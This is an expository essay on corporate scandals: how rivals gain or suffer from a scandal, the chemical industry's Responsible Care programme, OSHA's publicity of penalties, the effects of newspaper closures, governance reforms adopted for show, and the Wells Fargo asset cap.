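The clearest evidence that rivals gain from a scandal comes from churches. Hungerman (2011) estimated in *Substitution and Stigma* that the sexual abuse scandal in the Catholic Church reduced the number of Catholics in the United States by 2 million. Some gave up religious affiliation, while others joined different churches. By a rough calculation, the scandal brought non-Catholic faiths more than $3 billion in donations.

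Baptist churches gained significantly, but the Episcopal Church, which has bishops, priests and a form of worship similar to Catholicism's, did not. People who left Catholicism often chose a very different kind of church.

*When the Dust Settles* (Piazza and Jourdan, 2017) argues that scandals can benefit organisations that offer a close substitute. *After Scandal, Where Do Clients Go Next?* (Rice Business) adds that the rival must also appear more virtuous. The two claims seem to conflict, but they are compatible if "similar" refers to the needs a rival meets in one and to the features behind the scandal in the other. For example, a Baptist church meets many of the same needs as a Catholic one but lacks the priesthood and hierarchy at the centre of the Catholic Church's scandal. A rival is best placed when it meets the same needs and visibly lacks whatever went wrong.

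BMW's cars were certainly a substitute for Volkswagen's, but BMW couldn't easily show that its engineers had behaved differently. German carmakers had all used "German engineering" as a selling point, and firms that benefit from a shared national reputation are all at risk when one of them damages it.

Barnett and King point out that certification could separate good firms from bad ones only if it meets some demanding conditions. Membership must be too burdensome to be worthwhile for poor performers, and someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. If a scheme admits anyone who signs up, a scandal at one member gives outsiders a reason to doubt the rest.

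### The chemical industry after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one chemical company and another. (The King in both chemical studies is Andrew King, and the boycott research is by Brayden King.)

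In October 1989, the industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to pollution prevention. Nash compared codes of this kind and found that trade associations had imposed them only in industries that the public and government distrusted.

Barnett and King tested whether the programme protected the industry's reputation. They took 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations changed over the next five days. The table gives the effect of an average accident on firms that had a plant in the same product category.

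| Period | Loss in share value at other firms |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

For comparison, the firms that had the accidents lost an average of 1.01% over the whole period. In the years after Bhopal, investors marked down uninvolved firms about as much as they normally marked down the firm responsible. Similar firms again fared worse, with those in the same product category doing 0.88 percentage points worse than other chemical firms.

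These figures are less reliable than the sample of more than 30,000 price movements makes them look. Only 4% of the movements date from before Bhopal, so the first row is probably based on a handful of accidents. Chemical shares also tend to rise and fall together, so hundreds of price movements after one explosion provide much less information than price movements after hundreds of separate explosions would. Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the pattern.

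The programme helped because accidents at member firms stopped hurting other firms. Members got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. Barnett and King suggest that members' accidents stopped hurting others because members were more open. They gave thousands of plant tours and explained their risks to local officials, so people learned less from an accident. But Barnett and King didn't measure how much each firm communicated, and their explanation doesn't depend on members running safer or cleaner plants.

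### Whether members behaved better

King and Lenox studied chemical plants to assess Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. A board member of the industry association that ran it described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The program specified which procedures firms should have but not how much pollution they should cut. Each firm assessed its own progress, no outsider had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

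King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's total with the total they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry. A plant expected to emit 100 units that emitted 130 would count as dirty, even if a much larger plant emitted 500.

Firms that joined the programme were dirtier than average for their line of business, and they did not improve faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox looked only at what changed when firms joined or left. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, and the decline sped up after the programme began, but non-members accounted for the acceleration. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have looked worse because they reported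 their emissions more carefully.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study with more years of data, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion. They tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of progress.

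The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. An alternative method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66, or a reduction of about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Both estimates show a benefit, but it could be anything from modest to very large.

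The contrast may arise because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while a plant that emits a little more than it should attracts hardly any attention. Firms protecting a shared reputation have the most reason to prevent failures that outsiders notice. The programme's first code dealt with emergencies and relations with local communities, which fits this explanation, though none of these studies tests it directly.

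King and Lenox hoped that outside auditors would make the programme work. It began requiring third-party certification in 2005, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents. Confirming that a firm has the required procedures may not change much if those procedures don't require specific results.

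The Responsible Care programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell whether the programme contributed to the 6% fall.

### Shared blame and deterrence

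Misconduct can be more profitable for the firm that commits it if it also damages competitors' reputations. Customers punish an offender by switching to a competitor, and they have less reason to switch if every competitor looks just as bad.

In the earlier example, a shortcut saves a firm $10 million, with a 20% chance of exposure and a legal penalty of $20 million. If customers trust the firm's rivals, exposure would also cost it $40 million in lost business. The expected cost is then 20% of $60 million, or $12 million, which is more than the shortcut saves. If the scandal would instead taint the whole industry, the offender would lose only $20 million in business, because its customers would see no better alternative. Its rivals would lose $60 million between them. Total reputational losses would double to $80 million, but the offender's expected cost would fall to $8 million, making the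 shortcut profitable.

The rivals, however, now expect to lose a total of $12 million if the offender keeps taking the shortcut. If it would cost $3 million to monitor the offender and stop the shortcut, they would gain by sharing the bill, but each would prefer the others to pay. With 12 equal rivals, each expects to lose $1 million, so none will pay for the monitoring alone. A single rival that bears half the damage expects to lose $6 million, so it will pay the full $3 million if necessary.

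King and Lenox found roughly this pattern in who joined Responsible Care. Large, well-known firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to join, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Heavily polluting firms were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership shielded them from scrutiny. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes both this problem and free-riding to the fact that the whole industry often bears the consequences when self-regulation fails.

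Contagion also affects what rivals do when they discover misconduct. A firm that expects to win the offender's customers has a reason to tell the press, but one that expects to share the blame would prefer that the problem be fixed quietly or, failing that, stay secret. Monitoring by rivals that fear contagion may therefore reduce misconduct, but it may also reduce the chance that anyone outside the industry hears about it.

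After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators realised that an accident at any plant could threaten them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members to watch than the chemical association did, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also go to the government, and twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

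## What publicity does to later violations

Most industries have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' mutual inspections, so firms learn of another firm's offence from the news, if at all. The best evidence that such news changes conduct comes from Johnson's study of press releases by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Publicity about one workplace led to far fewer violations at others nearby. It is much less certain that the workplace in the news improved, although that question matters most for repeat misconduct.

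### Press releases and nearby workplaces

Johnson gives the example of a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, where OSHA found missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. On 16 April 2009, the agency issued $73,275 in penalties and put out a press release, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. At the time, OSHA's regional offices chose which cases to publicise, and some publicised almost none. In May, headquarters introduced the penalty thresholds of $40,000 and $45,000 for press releases. David Michaels, who headed the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the approach "regulation by shaming".

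Whether a penalty falls above or below the threshold depends partly on luck, because some inspectors are tougher than others and inspectors don't check every safety standard on every visit. Workplaces just above and just below the threshold had similar records of earlier inspections and violations, and were about equally likely to have a union.

OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so the managers most likely to read one ran nearby workplaces in the same industry. Johnson found that, over the next three years, inspectors recorded 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at such workplaces within 5 kilometres if the original offender's penalty had been just above the threshold rather than just below it. In this sample, passing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a release is 0.40 divided by 0.24,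 or about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

The table gives the results in Johnson's published appendix for workplaces in the same sector. Each row includes the workplaces in the rows above it.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Average violations without a release | Effect of a release | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 2.3 | −1.68 | −73% |
| Up to 10 km | 2.3 | −0.84 | −37% |
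| Up to 25 km | 2.2 | −0.81 | −37% |
| Up to 50 km | 2.2 | −0.66 | −30% |

The 73% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a fifth to a fall of nearly 100%. The evidence that violations fell at all is much stronger, because Johnson's 2017 draft reports several checks that could have exposed a false result. When Johnson replaced the real threshold with arbitrary ones, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, passing $40,000 made a difference only in the two regions that already used that threshold. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance, as we would expect if their managers ignored the news or thought it irrelevant.

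The improvement also doesn't seem to come from a change in which workplaces OSHA inspected. A press release cut later penalties at nearby workplaces by about 45% across all inspections and by about 43% in inspections OSHA had planned in advance, although the second estimate is just short of statistical significance.

### How one press release came to equal 210 inspections

In the published article, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson explained the calculation to the magazine *Safety+Health*. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 50 kilometres, and finds 30% fewer violations than it otherwise would. Earlier research had found that an ordinary inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 48%. The number of inspections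 that would achieve the same reduction is therefore roughly

311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 194

The gap between 194 and 210 is probably due to rounding. Johnson's 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more because it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres.

The figure of 210 inspections is rough, since the margin of error in the 30% fall alone gives a range from about 50 to about 340. The calculation also assumes that an inspection improves compliance only at the workplace OSHA visits. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* cites studies in which inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) improved compliance at nearby plants too. If OSHA's inspections have the same effect, a press release is equivalent to fewer than 210 inspections. OSHA also can't issue a release until an inspection has found something to publicise.

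New releases may also have less effect as employers get used to the policy. The effect of a single release showed no clear sign of fading over three years, but *Does Publicizing Enforcement Deter Future Crime?* (Johnson 2013), an early draft of the study, found that each new release had less effect the longer the policy had been running. This would make sense if local employers learn from the first few releases that OSHA publicises large penalties, and learn little from later ones. Violations could stay low even though each additional release achieves less.

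OSHA largely abandoned the policy in 2017. Barab (2017), in *OSHA Enforcement Update*, counted only three new enforcement releases between late April and mid-June, while a $569,463 penalty went unannounced. Johnson's data end in 2013, so they can't show whether violations rose again once employers stopped expecting publicity.

### Injuries, unions and the reason employers respond

Fewer recorded violations could mean that managers got better at hiding them. Serious injuries are harder to hide, so Johnson also counted the inspections OSHA opened after a death or after an accident that put at least three workers in hospital. In the 2017 draft, areas where a penalty had just passed the threshold had 0.13 (47%) fewer of these inspections over three years. The number of planned inspections hardly changed, so a general decline in OSHA's activity doesn't explain the result.

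The size of the injury effect is less believable than its direction. Passing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 20 percentage points, so a fall of 0.13 accident inspections implies that each release prevented about 0.65 of them, when the comparison areas averaged fewer than 0.3. The study probably has too few serious accidents to measure the effect well.

Employers seem to have responded only where unions were strong. Within 10 kilometres, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection in counties where unions were relatively common, and to no change where they were rare. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers covered by a union contract refuse to pay dues. A release led to 1.69 fewer violations in states without these laws and had no detectable effect in states with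 them.

Johnson concludes that employers improve safety to avoid costly demands from their workers. Workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby may ask about the guardrails at their own, and their employer has more reason to listen if they might strike or unionise. In the 2017 draft, workplaces in strongly unionised areas improved whether or not they had a union themselves. However, luck decided only which workplaces got publicity. Areas with weak unions differ in other ways, including other laws that favour employers, and some of those differences could explain the contrast with strongly unionised areas.

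Publicity could also work without threatening an employer's reputation. OSHA inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, so a press release may simply remind managers that inspectors exist and can impose large fines. Johnson tested one version of this idea, that managers were learning what OSHA cared about. If so, they should have corrected mainly the kinds of violation that inspectors had found at the publicised workplace. In the published results, these violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the first group was smaller to begin with, so it fell by 25% and the others by 15%. Managers may therefore have learned something about OSHA's priorities. This doesn't easily explain the union results, since OSHA can fine employers in both kinds of state.

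### The workplace in the news

When Johnson leaves out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the result for neighbouring workplaces holds, but the apparent fall in violations at the publicised workplaces themselves could easily be due to chance. The evidence on penalties is weaker still. Later penalties were lower at the workplaces just above the threshold across all inspections, but higher when the triggered inspections are left out, though this second difference could also easily be due to chance.

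This finding has not become firmer in later versions of the study. In 2013, Johnson reported that the estimates for publicised workplaces were imprecise and changed with the range of penalties included. The 2017 draft called them "suggestive", though all of them indicated improvement. In the published appendix, one of the four estimates indicates the opposite. The data are compatible with both a large improvement at publicised workplaces and none.

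The workplace in the news may respond less strongly to the publicity. Its recent inspection and large fine may already have led it to fix the worst hazards, leaving fewer improvements for publicity to prompt. Johnson also suggests that a workplace with a damaged reputation may have little reason to improve if outsiders rarely get to see the improvement.

The study also follows workplaces rather than companies, so the comparison can't show whether a company that fixes the plant in the news neglects another one 500 kilometres away.

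Some research on company governance does find that firms improved after exposure. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter) describes a study by Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales of how Russian companies responded to press coverage of governance violations. Negative coverage in the British and American press led to better governance, apparently because the wider publicity put pressure on both the companies and Russian regulators. This is closer to specific deterrence than Johnson's result for neighbouring workplaces. But if regulators stepped in, they were responsible for some of the improvement, and similar coverage might achieve less where regulators ignore the press.

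Heese and colleagues contrast this with a study by Core, Guay and Larcker, which found that American companies didn't change executives' pay after critical coverage. High pay is usually legal, so a regulator has less reason to act on the coverage. That may explain why the two studies' results differ, although the studies also cover different countries and different conduct.

### When the local newspaper closes

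Newspaper closures allow a test of what happens when publicity is removed. Heese and colleagues studied 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 plants, shops and other sites belonging to listed companies. They compared changes at these sites with changes at sites elsewhere in the same state. In the three years after a closure, recorded violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

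Heese and colleagues infer that the violations after a closure were more serious on average. That doesn't necessarily follow. Most sites have no violations in a given year, so the researchers measured changes in the logarithm of one plus the number of violations, and of one plus the penalty in dollars. Suppose that, after a closure, an extra 1.5 sites in every 100 commit one violation with a typical penalty of $15,000. The two measures then rise by

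- violations: 0.015 × ln(2) = 0.010, or about 1.0%
- penalties: 0.015 × ln(15,001) = 0.144, or about 15.5%

Both published figures could therefore come from the same small increase in ordinary violations. The average site had 0.16 violations a year, so an extra 0.015 would be a rise of about 9%, considerably more than a reader would infer from the 1.1% figure.

Several results count against the idea that local economic decline caused both the newspaper closures and the rise in violations. Violations rose mainly in counties that had few newspapers to begin with. The rise was mainly at sites of larger companies and of companies that local papers had covered more, even though less prominent companies operated in the same counties. Violations also rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers across the country.

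More frequent inspections don't seem to explain the rise either, at least in workplace safety, since OSHA didn't inspect significantly more often after a newspaper closed. A closure could make violations harder to discover, in which case the true increase was larger than the recorded one. Toxic releases, which plants report whether or not they have broken a rule, rose by about 18.3% at the 862 sites with data.

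The result is somewhat surprising, because local newspapers depend on local companies for advertising, and many of their readers may work for those companies. Heese and colleagues cite research on DuPont's pollution that found the local press reluctant to criticise the company. Even a reluctant newspaper may still restrain managers if they can't be sure which stories it will print.

*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found a similar pattern among individual financial advisers. It covered about 950,000 American advisers and 247 newspaper closures. Misconduct included settled customer complaints, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing, and penalties from courts or regulators. In an average year, about 72 advisers in 10,000 had at least one such case. After a local newspaper closed, that number rose by about 14, an increase of 19.28%.

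A comparison with economically similar counties within 75 miles gives a smaller increase of 7.74%. This is probably the safer estimate, because nearby counties are more likely to share regional conditions. Part of the difference comes from a change in statistical method, though, since the new method gives an increase of about 10% even without the matching.

Li and colleagues also asked whether advisers were behaving worse or were just more likely to be caught. A newspaper that relied on brokerages for advertising might have distracted its readers from misconduct, so that more of it came to light after the paper closed. If so, the increase should have been smaller near offices of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, because investigators there depend less on local news. But the increases were nearly the same, at 0.155 percentage points within 100 miles of an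 office and 0.166 points farther away.

Cases that customers hadn't started, such as dismissals and regulatory penalties, also rose, which a sudden increase in customers' vigilance would not explain. These tests make the most obvious alternative explanation unlikely, though they can't rule out every change in detection.

After a closure, advisers were also less likely to lose their jobs over misconduct. Only about half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, according to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite. A brokerage can quietly keep an adviser who brings in money, but this becomes harder once clients have read about the case. Local coverage may therefore reduce repeat offending partly by leading brokerages to dismiss offenders, even if it doesn't reform them.

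### What managers remember

Publicity can deter other firms only if their managers hear about the offence and remember it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested this with eight penalties that the EPA announced in 2000. One was a 12-month sentence for an executive at a Denver electroplating company who had let metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. The researchers spoke by telephone to the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states as the offenders.

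Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. But 89% could recall at least one company that had paid an environmental fine in the previous year or two, and 63% said they had taken action after hearing about a penalty elsewhere. Most had reviewed their compliance programmes, and 32% had changed equipment.

Managers had only a vague knowledge of the fines. The median manager recalled eight across the country, although 31 companies had paid one in Louisiana alone in a single year. When the researchers described the case from the manager's industry, 68% of those who guessed the fine put it at about a tenth of the actual amount. Managers who thought that offenders were likely to be caught and fined were no more likely to have acted than those who didn't. This is a problem for the simple formula in which a firm weighs its gain against the probability and size of the penalty.

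Thornton and colleagues think news of a penalty works mostly by reminding managers who already intend to comply to check that their staff are following the rules, and by reassuring them that competitors who cheat get caught. The survey can't establish this, because it relies on what managers say they did, and more conscientious managers may remember more cases. But a reminder could explain how a single story leads to improvements at dozens of workplaces where nobody had meant to break the law.

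If publicity works by reminding employers of the rules, that would also explain why it might do less to change the original offender's behavior. A company that has just paid a fine already knows the rules, as does one that broke them deliberately. But reminders should work equally well whether unions in the area are weak or strong, and Johnson found that publicity had less effect where unions were weak. Some employers evidently respond to publicity only when someone has the power to act on it.

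### From local plants to national companies

Local publicity can influence even large companies. Heese and colleagues' sample includes about 80% of the Fortune 500, and newspaper closures had the greatest effect at sites of the larger companies. In Thornton and colleagues' survey, respondents at facilities of companies with at least 100 employees were more likely than others to say they had acted on news of a penalty.

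However, a local manager can prevent most of the violations in these studies. More than half of those in the newspaper study concerned workplace safety, and the median penalty was about $15,000. A plant manager can install a guardrail after reading about an accident nearby, but can't redesign the company's main product or correct its accounts. Executives at headquarters make those decisions, and they may never see the local paper and don't have to face the plant's workers.

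The size of the area a newspaper serves also matters. Between 5 and 50 kilometres from a publicised workplace, a press release led to 1.29 fewer violations per inspection where the main newspaper served a small area, and 0.42 fewer where it served a large one. Johnson found that smaller papers were more likely to cover a release. National attention is much harder to get. Thornton and colleagues found that only ten of 40 EPA press releases received wide coverage, apparently because the fine exceeded $4 million or someone got an unusually long prison sentence.

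A scandal at a national company can easily meet that standard, but extra publicity may then have less effect. Its competitors will probably hear about the offence anyway, and their lawyers already know what regulators can do. The workplaces near a publicised plant may have improved so much because their managers had rarely thought about OSHA before.

Publicity can still get the attention of a large company's top executives. In July 2015, OSHA announced proposed fines of $273,000 against DuPont after four workers died at its plant in La Porte, Texas, and Michaels publicly criticised the company's safety systems. Michaels told *Safety+Health* that DuPont's chief executive came to see him because of the press release. The fine was trivial for a company of DuPont's size, so the criticism probably mattered more to the chief executive than the money. But the meeting doesn't show that DuPont's plants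 became safer, and there was no nearly identical company without the publicity to compare it with.

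## Governance reforms that leave conduct unchanged

After public criticism of the kind OSHA directed at DuPont, companies often announce a new ethics office, board committee or code of conduct. Outsiders can easily see these changes but rarely see what happens on a sales floor or production line, so a company may satisfy its critics while its staff work as before.

### Unused policies and useless ones

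*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic account of decoupling. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, and that doing so helps them win acceptance and resources. Organisations then keep these structures separate from their daily work to protect that work from outside expectations. Meyer and Rowan developed the idea by studying education, where official standards could have little connection with how teachers taught.

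Decoupling formal policy from daily work isn't always dishonest, since teachers, for example, may know better than officials how to run a lesson. After a scandal, though, critics usually want the company to change its daily work.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) considers policies that companies carry out faithfully without achieving their aim, as well as policies they never put into practice. A bank that promises to train its sales staff in ethics might never run the course, or it might train everyone but keep the same impossible sales quota, leaving its customers no safer. An auditor who checks only attendance would notice if the course never ran, but not if it made no difference. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have had policies that were followed but ineffective, since outside certification of members' procedures had no discernible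 effect on emissions.

### Buybacks that companies announced but didn't finish

Researchers can seldom measure decoupling in many companies at once, but they can with share buybacks, because a company announces how many of its own shares it plans to buy and financial data show how many it bought. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies at a time when investors wanted proof that managers weren't wasting spare cash on acquisitions and perks. The companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

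In an average year, a company with a plan bought only 9% of the shares available under it. If it bought 9% of the remaining shares every year for five years, the proportion of the original total it bought would be

1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38

Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by also chairing it or by having been there longer than most directors. But a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average, or above roughly five in six others, lowered yearly purchases by only about 0.4 percentage points.

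Companies also bought back less stock if they had previously left executive pay plans unused, or if they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own buybacks. Westphal and Zajac conclude that managers learn from experience and from each other that they can adopt a policy without carrying it out. If so, a company that gets away with an empty reform is more likely to offer another.

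Investors did little to discourage this. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes a later study by the same researchers of 860 buyback announcements between 1980 and 1994. From the mid-1980s, share prices tended to rise on the news, and the rises grew larger even as companies completed less of the buybacks they announced. In the researchers' view, investors had come to believe so strongly in returning cash to shareholders that they paid little attention to whether companies did so.

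The same thing happened with plans that tied executives' pay to long-term results. Companies never granted any shares under 54% of these plans, but *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) found that share prices rose whether or not a company used its plan. Adopting a plan without using it also made companies less likely to introduce other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board, so a symbolic reform can do harm by relieving the pressure for substantive change.

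Managers who announce a buyback may be revealing that they think the shares are undervalued, which is useful to know even if they never buy any. A rise in the share price therefore doesn't prove that investors were fooled. Managers also have less reason to buy once the price has risen. This explanation works less well for unused pay plans. It is also uncertain how far either result applies after misconduct. These companies were responding to general demands from investors, and people who have just learned that a company lied may check its promises more carefully.

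### New directors after a fraud

In *Restoring trust after fraud*, Farber (2005) studied 87 companies that the US securities regulator had identified as manipulating their accounts. In the year before detection, they had fewer outside directors than comparable companies and fewer financial experts on their audit committees, and their chief executives were more likely to chair the board. Three years after detection, they matched the comparison companies in outside directors, and their audit committees met more often.

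The number of analysts following the companies did not rise after the reforms, and neither did the holdings of large institutions. But the share prices of companies that improved their governance performed better, even after Farber accounted for earnings. Investors may have valued the new boards, or companies with better prospects may have found it easier to recruit good directors.

In *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud* (2006), Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues found a similar increase in outside directors at companies accused of a wider range of offences. In the long run, the accused companies' shares performed about as well as their peers'. But share prices and analyst coverage can't establish whether the companies stopped cheating, because they only show whether outsiders regained confidence.

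Evidence on conduct is less encouraging, though it concerns companies in general. After Enron and other scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which relied partly on independent directors and audit committees to prevent abuses. According to the University of Michigan's *Faith in independent directors misplaced* (2017), class action settlements had not declined 15 years later, and both executives and outside directors were still manipulating the timing of stock options to increase their value. The options manipulation is stronger evidence than the settlements, because the directors who were supposed to prevent abuses took part.

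### Compliance programmes that staff can ignore

A board meets only a few times a year, so companies rely on compliance programmes to influence everyday work. These programmes usually include written rules, training and staff who look for violations. *The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) examined a large financial services firm where deceptive sales practices had become widespread. The firm had a compliance programme but kept it apart from its core business. The programme made the firm look legitimate while the deception became routine. When the deception came out, the firm lost the good standing the programme had helped to protect.

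This is a single case, which MacLean and Behnam used to develop a theory. *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, a later study by MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, surveyed 182 professionals in the drug and financial industries and found that decoupled ethics programmes were associated with cynicism and unethical behaviour among staff. Employees may behave worse once they see that managers don't take the rules seriously. But dishonest workplaces could also be more likely to neglect their ethics programmes, and a survey of this kind can't easily separate the two explanations.

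Even a compliance programme that managers take seriously may cover the wrong things. *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) argues that companies have built their programmes around areas where the authorities have been active, such as bribery and money laundering, and that the programmes expressly tolerate some misconduct. A company that reforms this way after a scandal may prevent the same offence from recurring but fail to prevent a different one.

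### When firms keep their promises to police themselves

Some companies do follow through on commitments to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had made such a commitment were more likely to honor it if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, or if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to honor it.

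Surveillance may have helped where threats did not because an inspector who visits regularly can notice a broken promise, whereas a company under threat has a reason to promise whatever will make the threat go away. Short and Toffel emphasise motivation, arguing that some kinds of enforcement can undermine a firm's own sense that it ought to comply. Alternatively, facilities that volunteered without a threat may already have intended to improve.

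Short and Toffel found that facilities were less likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves if they had a poor record or made the commitment under threat. Both are often true of a company that has just been through a scandal, so the results give little reason to expect its promises to prevent repeat misconduct. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

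### Wells Fargo and the asset cap

Wells Fargo made its reforms under unusually strict supervision. To meet managers' sales quotas, employees had opened credit card and checking accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties and $5 million to customers, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo's long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025).

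By the time Wells Fargo settled with regulators in 2016, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for improper sales. Most were junior, and the bank had kept its sales goals, so their replacements faced the same pressure to cheat. Within weeks of the settlement, its chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned and the bank abolished the goals for branch staff. Abolishing the goals was a more substantial reform than the dismissals because it changed what employees had to do each day.

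In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. It also required the bank to replace three directors, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that four directors were forced out.

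The asset cap kept costing Wells Fargo money until the bank met its conditions, whereas a fine costs the same whether or not the company reforms afterwards. American Banker reported that the bank earned $21.3 billion in 2025 and ended the year with $2.08 trillion in assets, which works out to a return of about 1%. It had grown $130 billion beyond the old limit. If the new assets earned the same return, keeping the cap would have cost the bank about $1.3 billion a year, seven times the penalties of 2016. This is a rough estimate, since new business may be more or less profitable than the old.

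Wells Fargo had to do more than promise reform before the Federal Reserve would remove the cap. Wells Fargo (2025) lists requirements to make the board more effective and to improve the company-wide programmes for managing compliance and operational risk. An independent reviewer had to examine the work. The Federal Reserve then made its own assessment, lifted the cap in June 2025 and left the rest of the order in force (Federal Reserve, 2025). After nearly a decade of work, the bank had shown that the changes made its risk management effective and had completed two outside reviews, and the Federal Reserve ended the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

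Reputation and law are hard to separate in this case because the scandal became national news through a legal settlement, and public anger may have encouraged regulators to go further. Reputation probably contributed a good deal to the early changes, since Stumpf left and the bank ended its sales goals more than a year before the cap. Rebuilding the bank's controls took far longer than the roughly four months that scandals deterred job-seekers in Gadgil and Sockin's study.

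The order also gave senior managers a lasting reason to finish the work. The board paid chief executive Charlie Scharf $40 million for 2025, partly because the bank had emerged from the order. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, board oversight and "strict supervision" in a statement carried by Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Barr had led the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks until February 2025, so he had an interest in praising it. Still, legal constraint seems the better explanation for the later reforms, though nobody can observe what the bank would have done without it.

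The end of the order doesn't prove that the bank now behaves well. Seven enforcement actions against Wells Fargo ended in less than five months of 2025, early in the second Trump administration, and more lenient regulators could explain some of that. Leniency is a less likely explanation for lifting the asset cap, because Barr, an appointee of the previous administration, supported that decision. In September 2024, more than six years into the order, another regulator found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering.

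### How an empty policy can become real

A policy adopted for show can still change how a company behaves. Staff can quote a code of conduct to a manager who asks them to break it, and an ethics officer hired for appearances may take the job seriously. A public promise also gives journalists and shareholders something to hold the company to.

Share buybacks offer some support for the view that disclosure changes conduct. From January 2004, the US securities regulator made companies disclose how many of their own shares they had bought each quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete the buybacks they announced. Companies may also have had more cash than in earlier years, so disclosure might not explain the whole increase.

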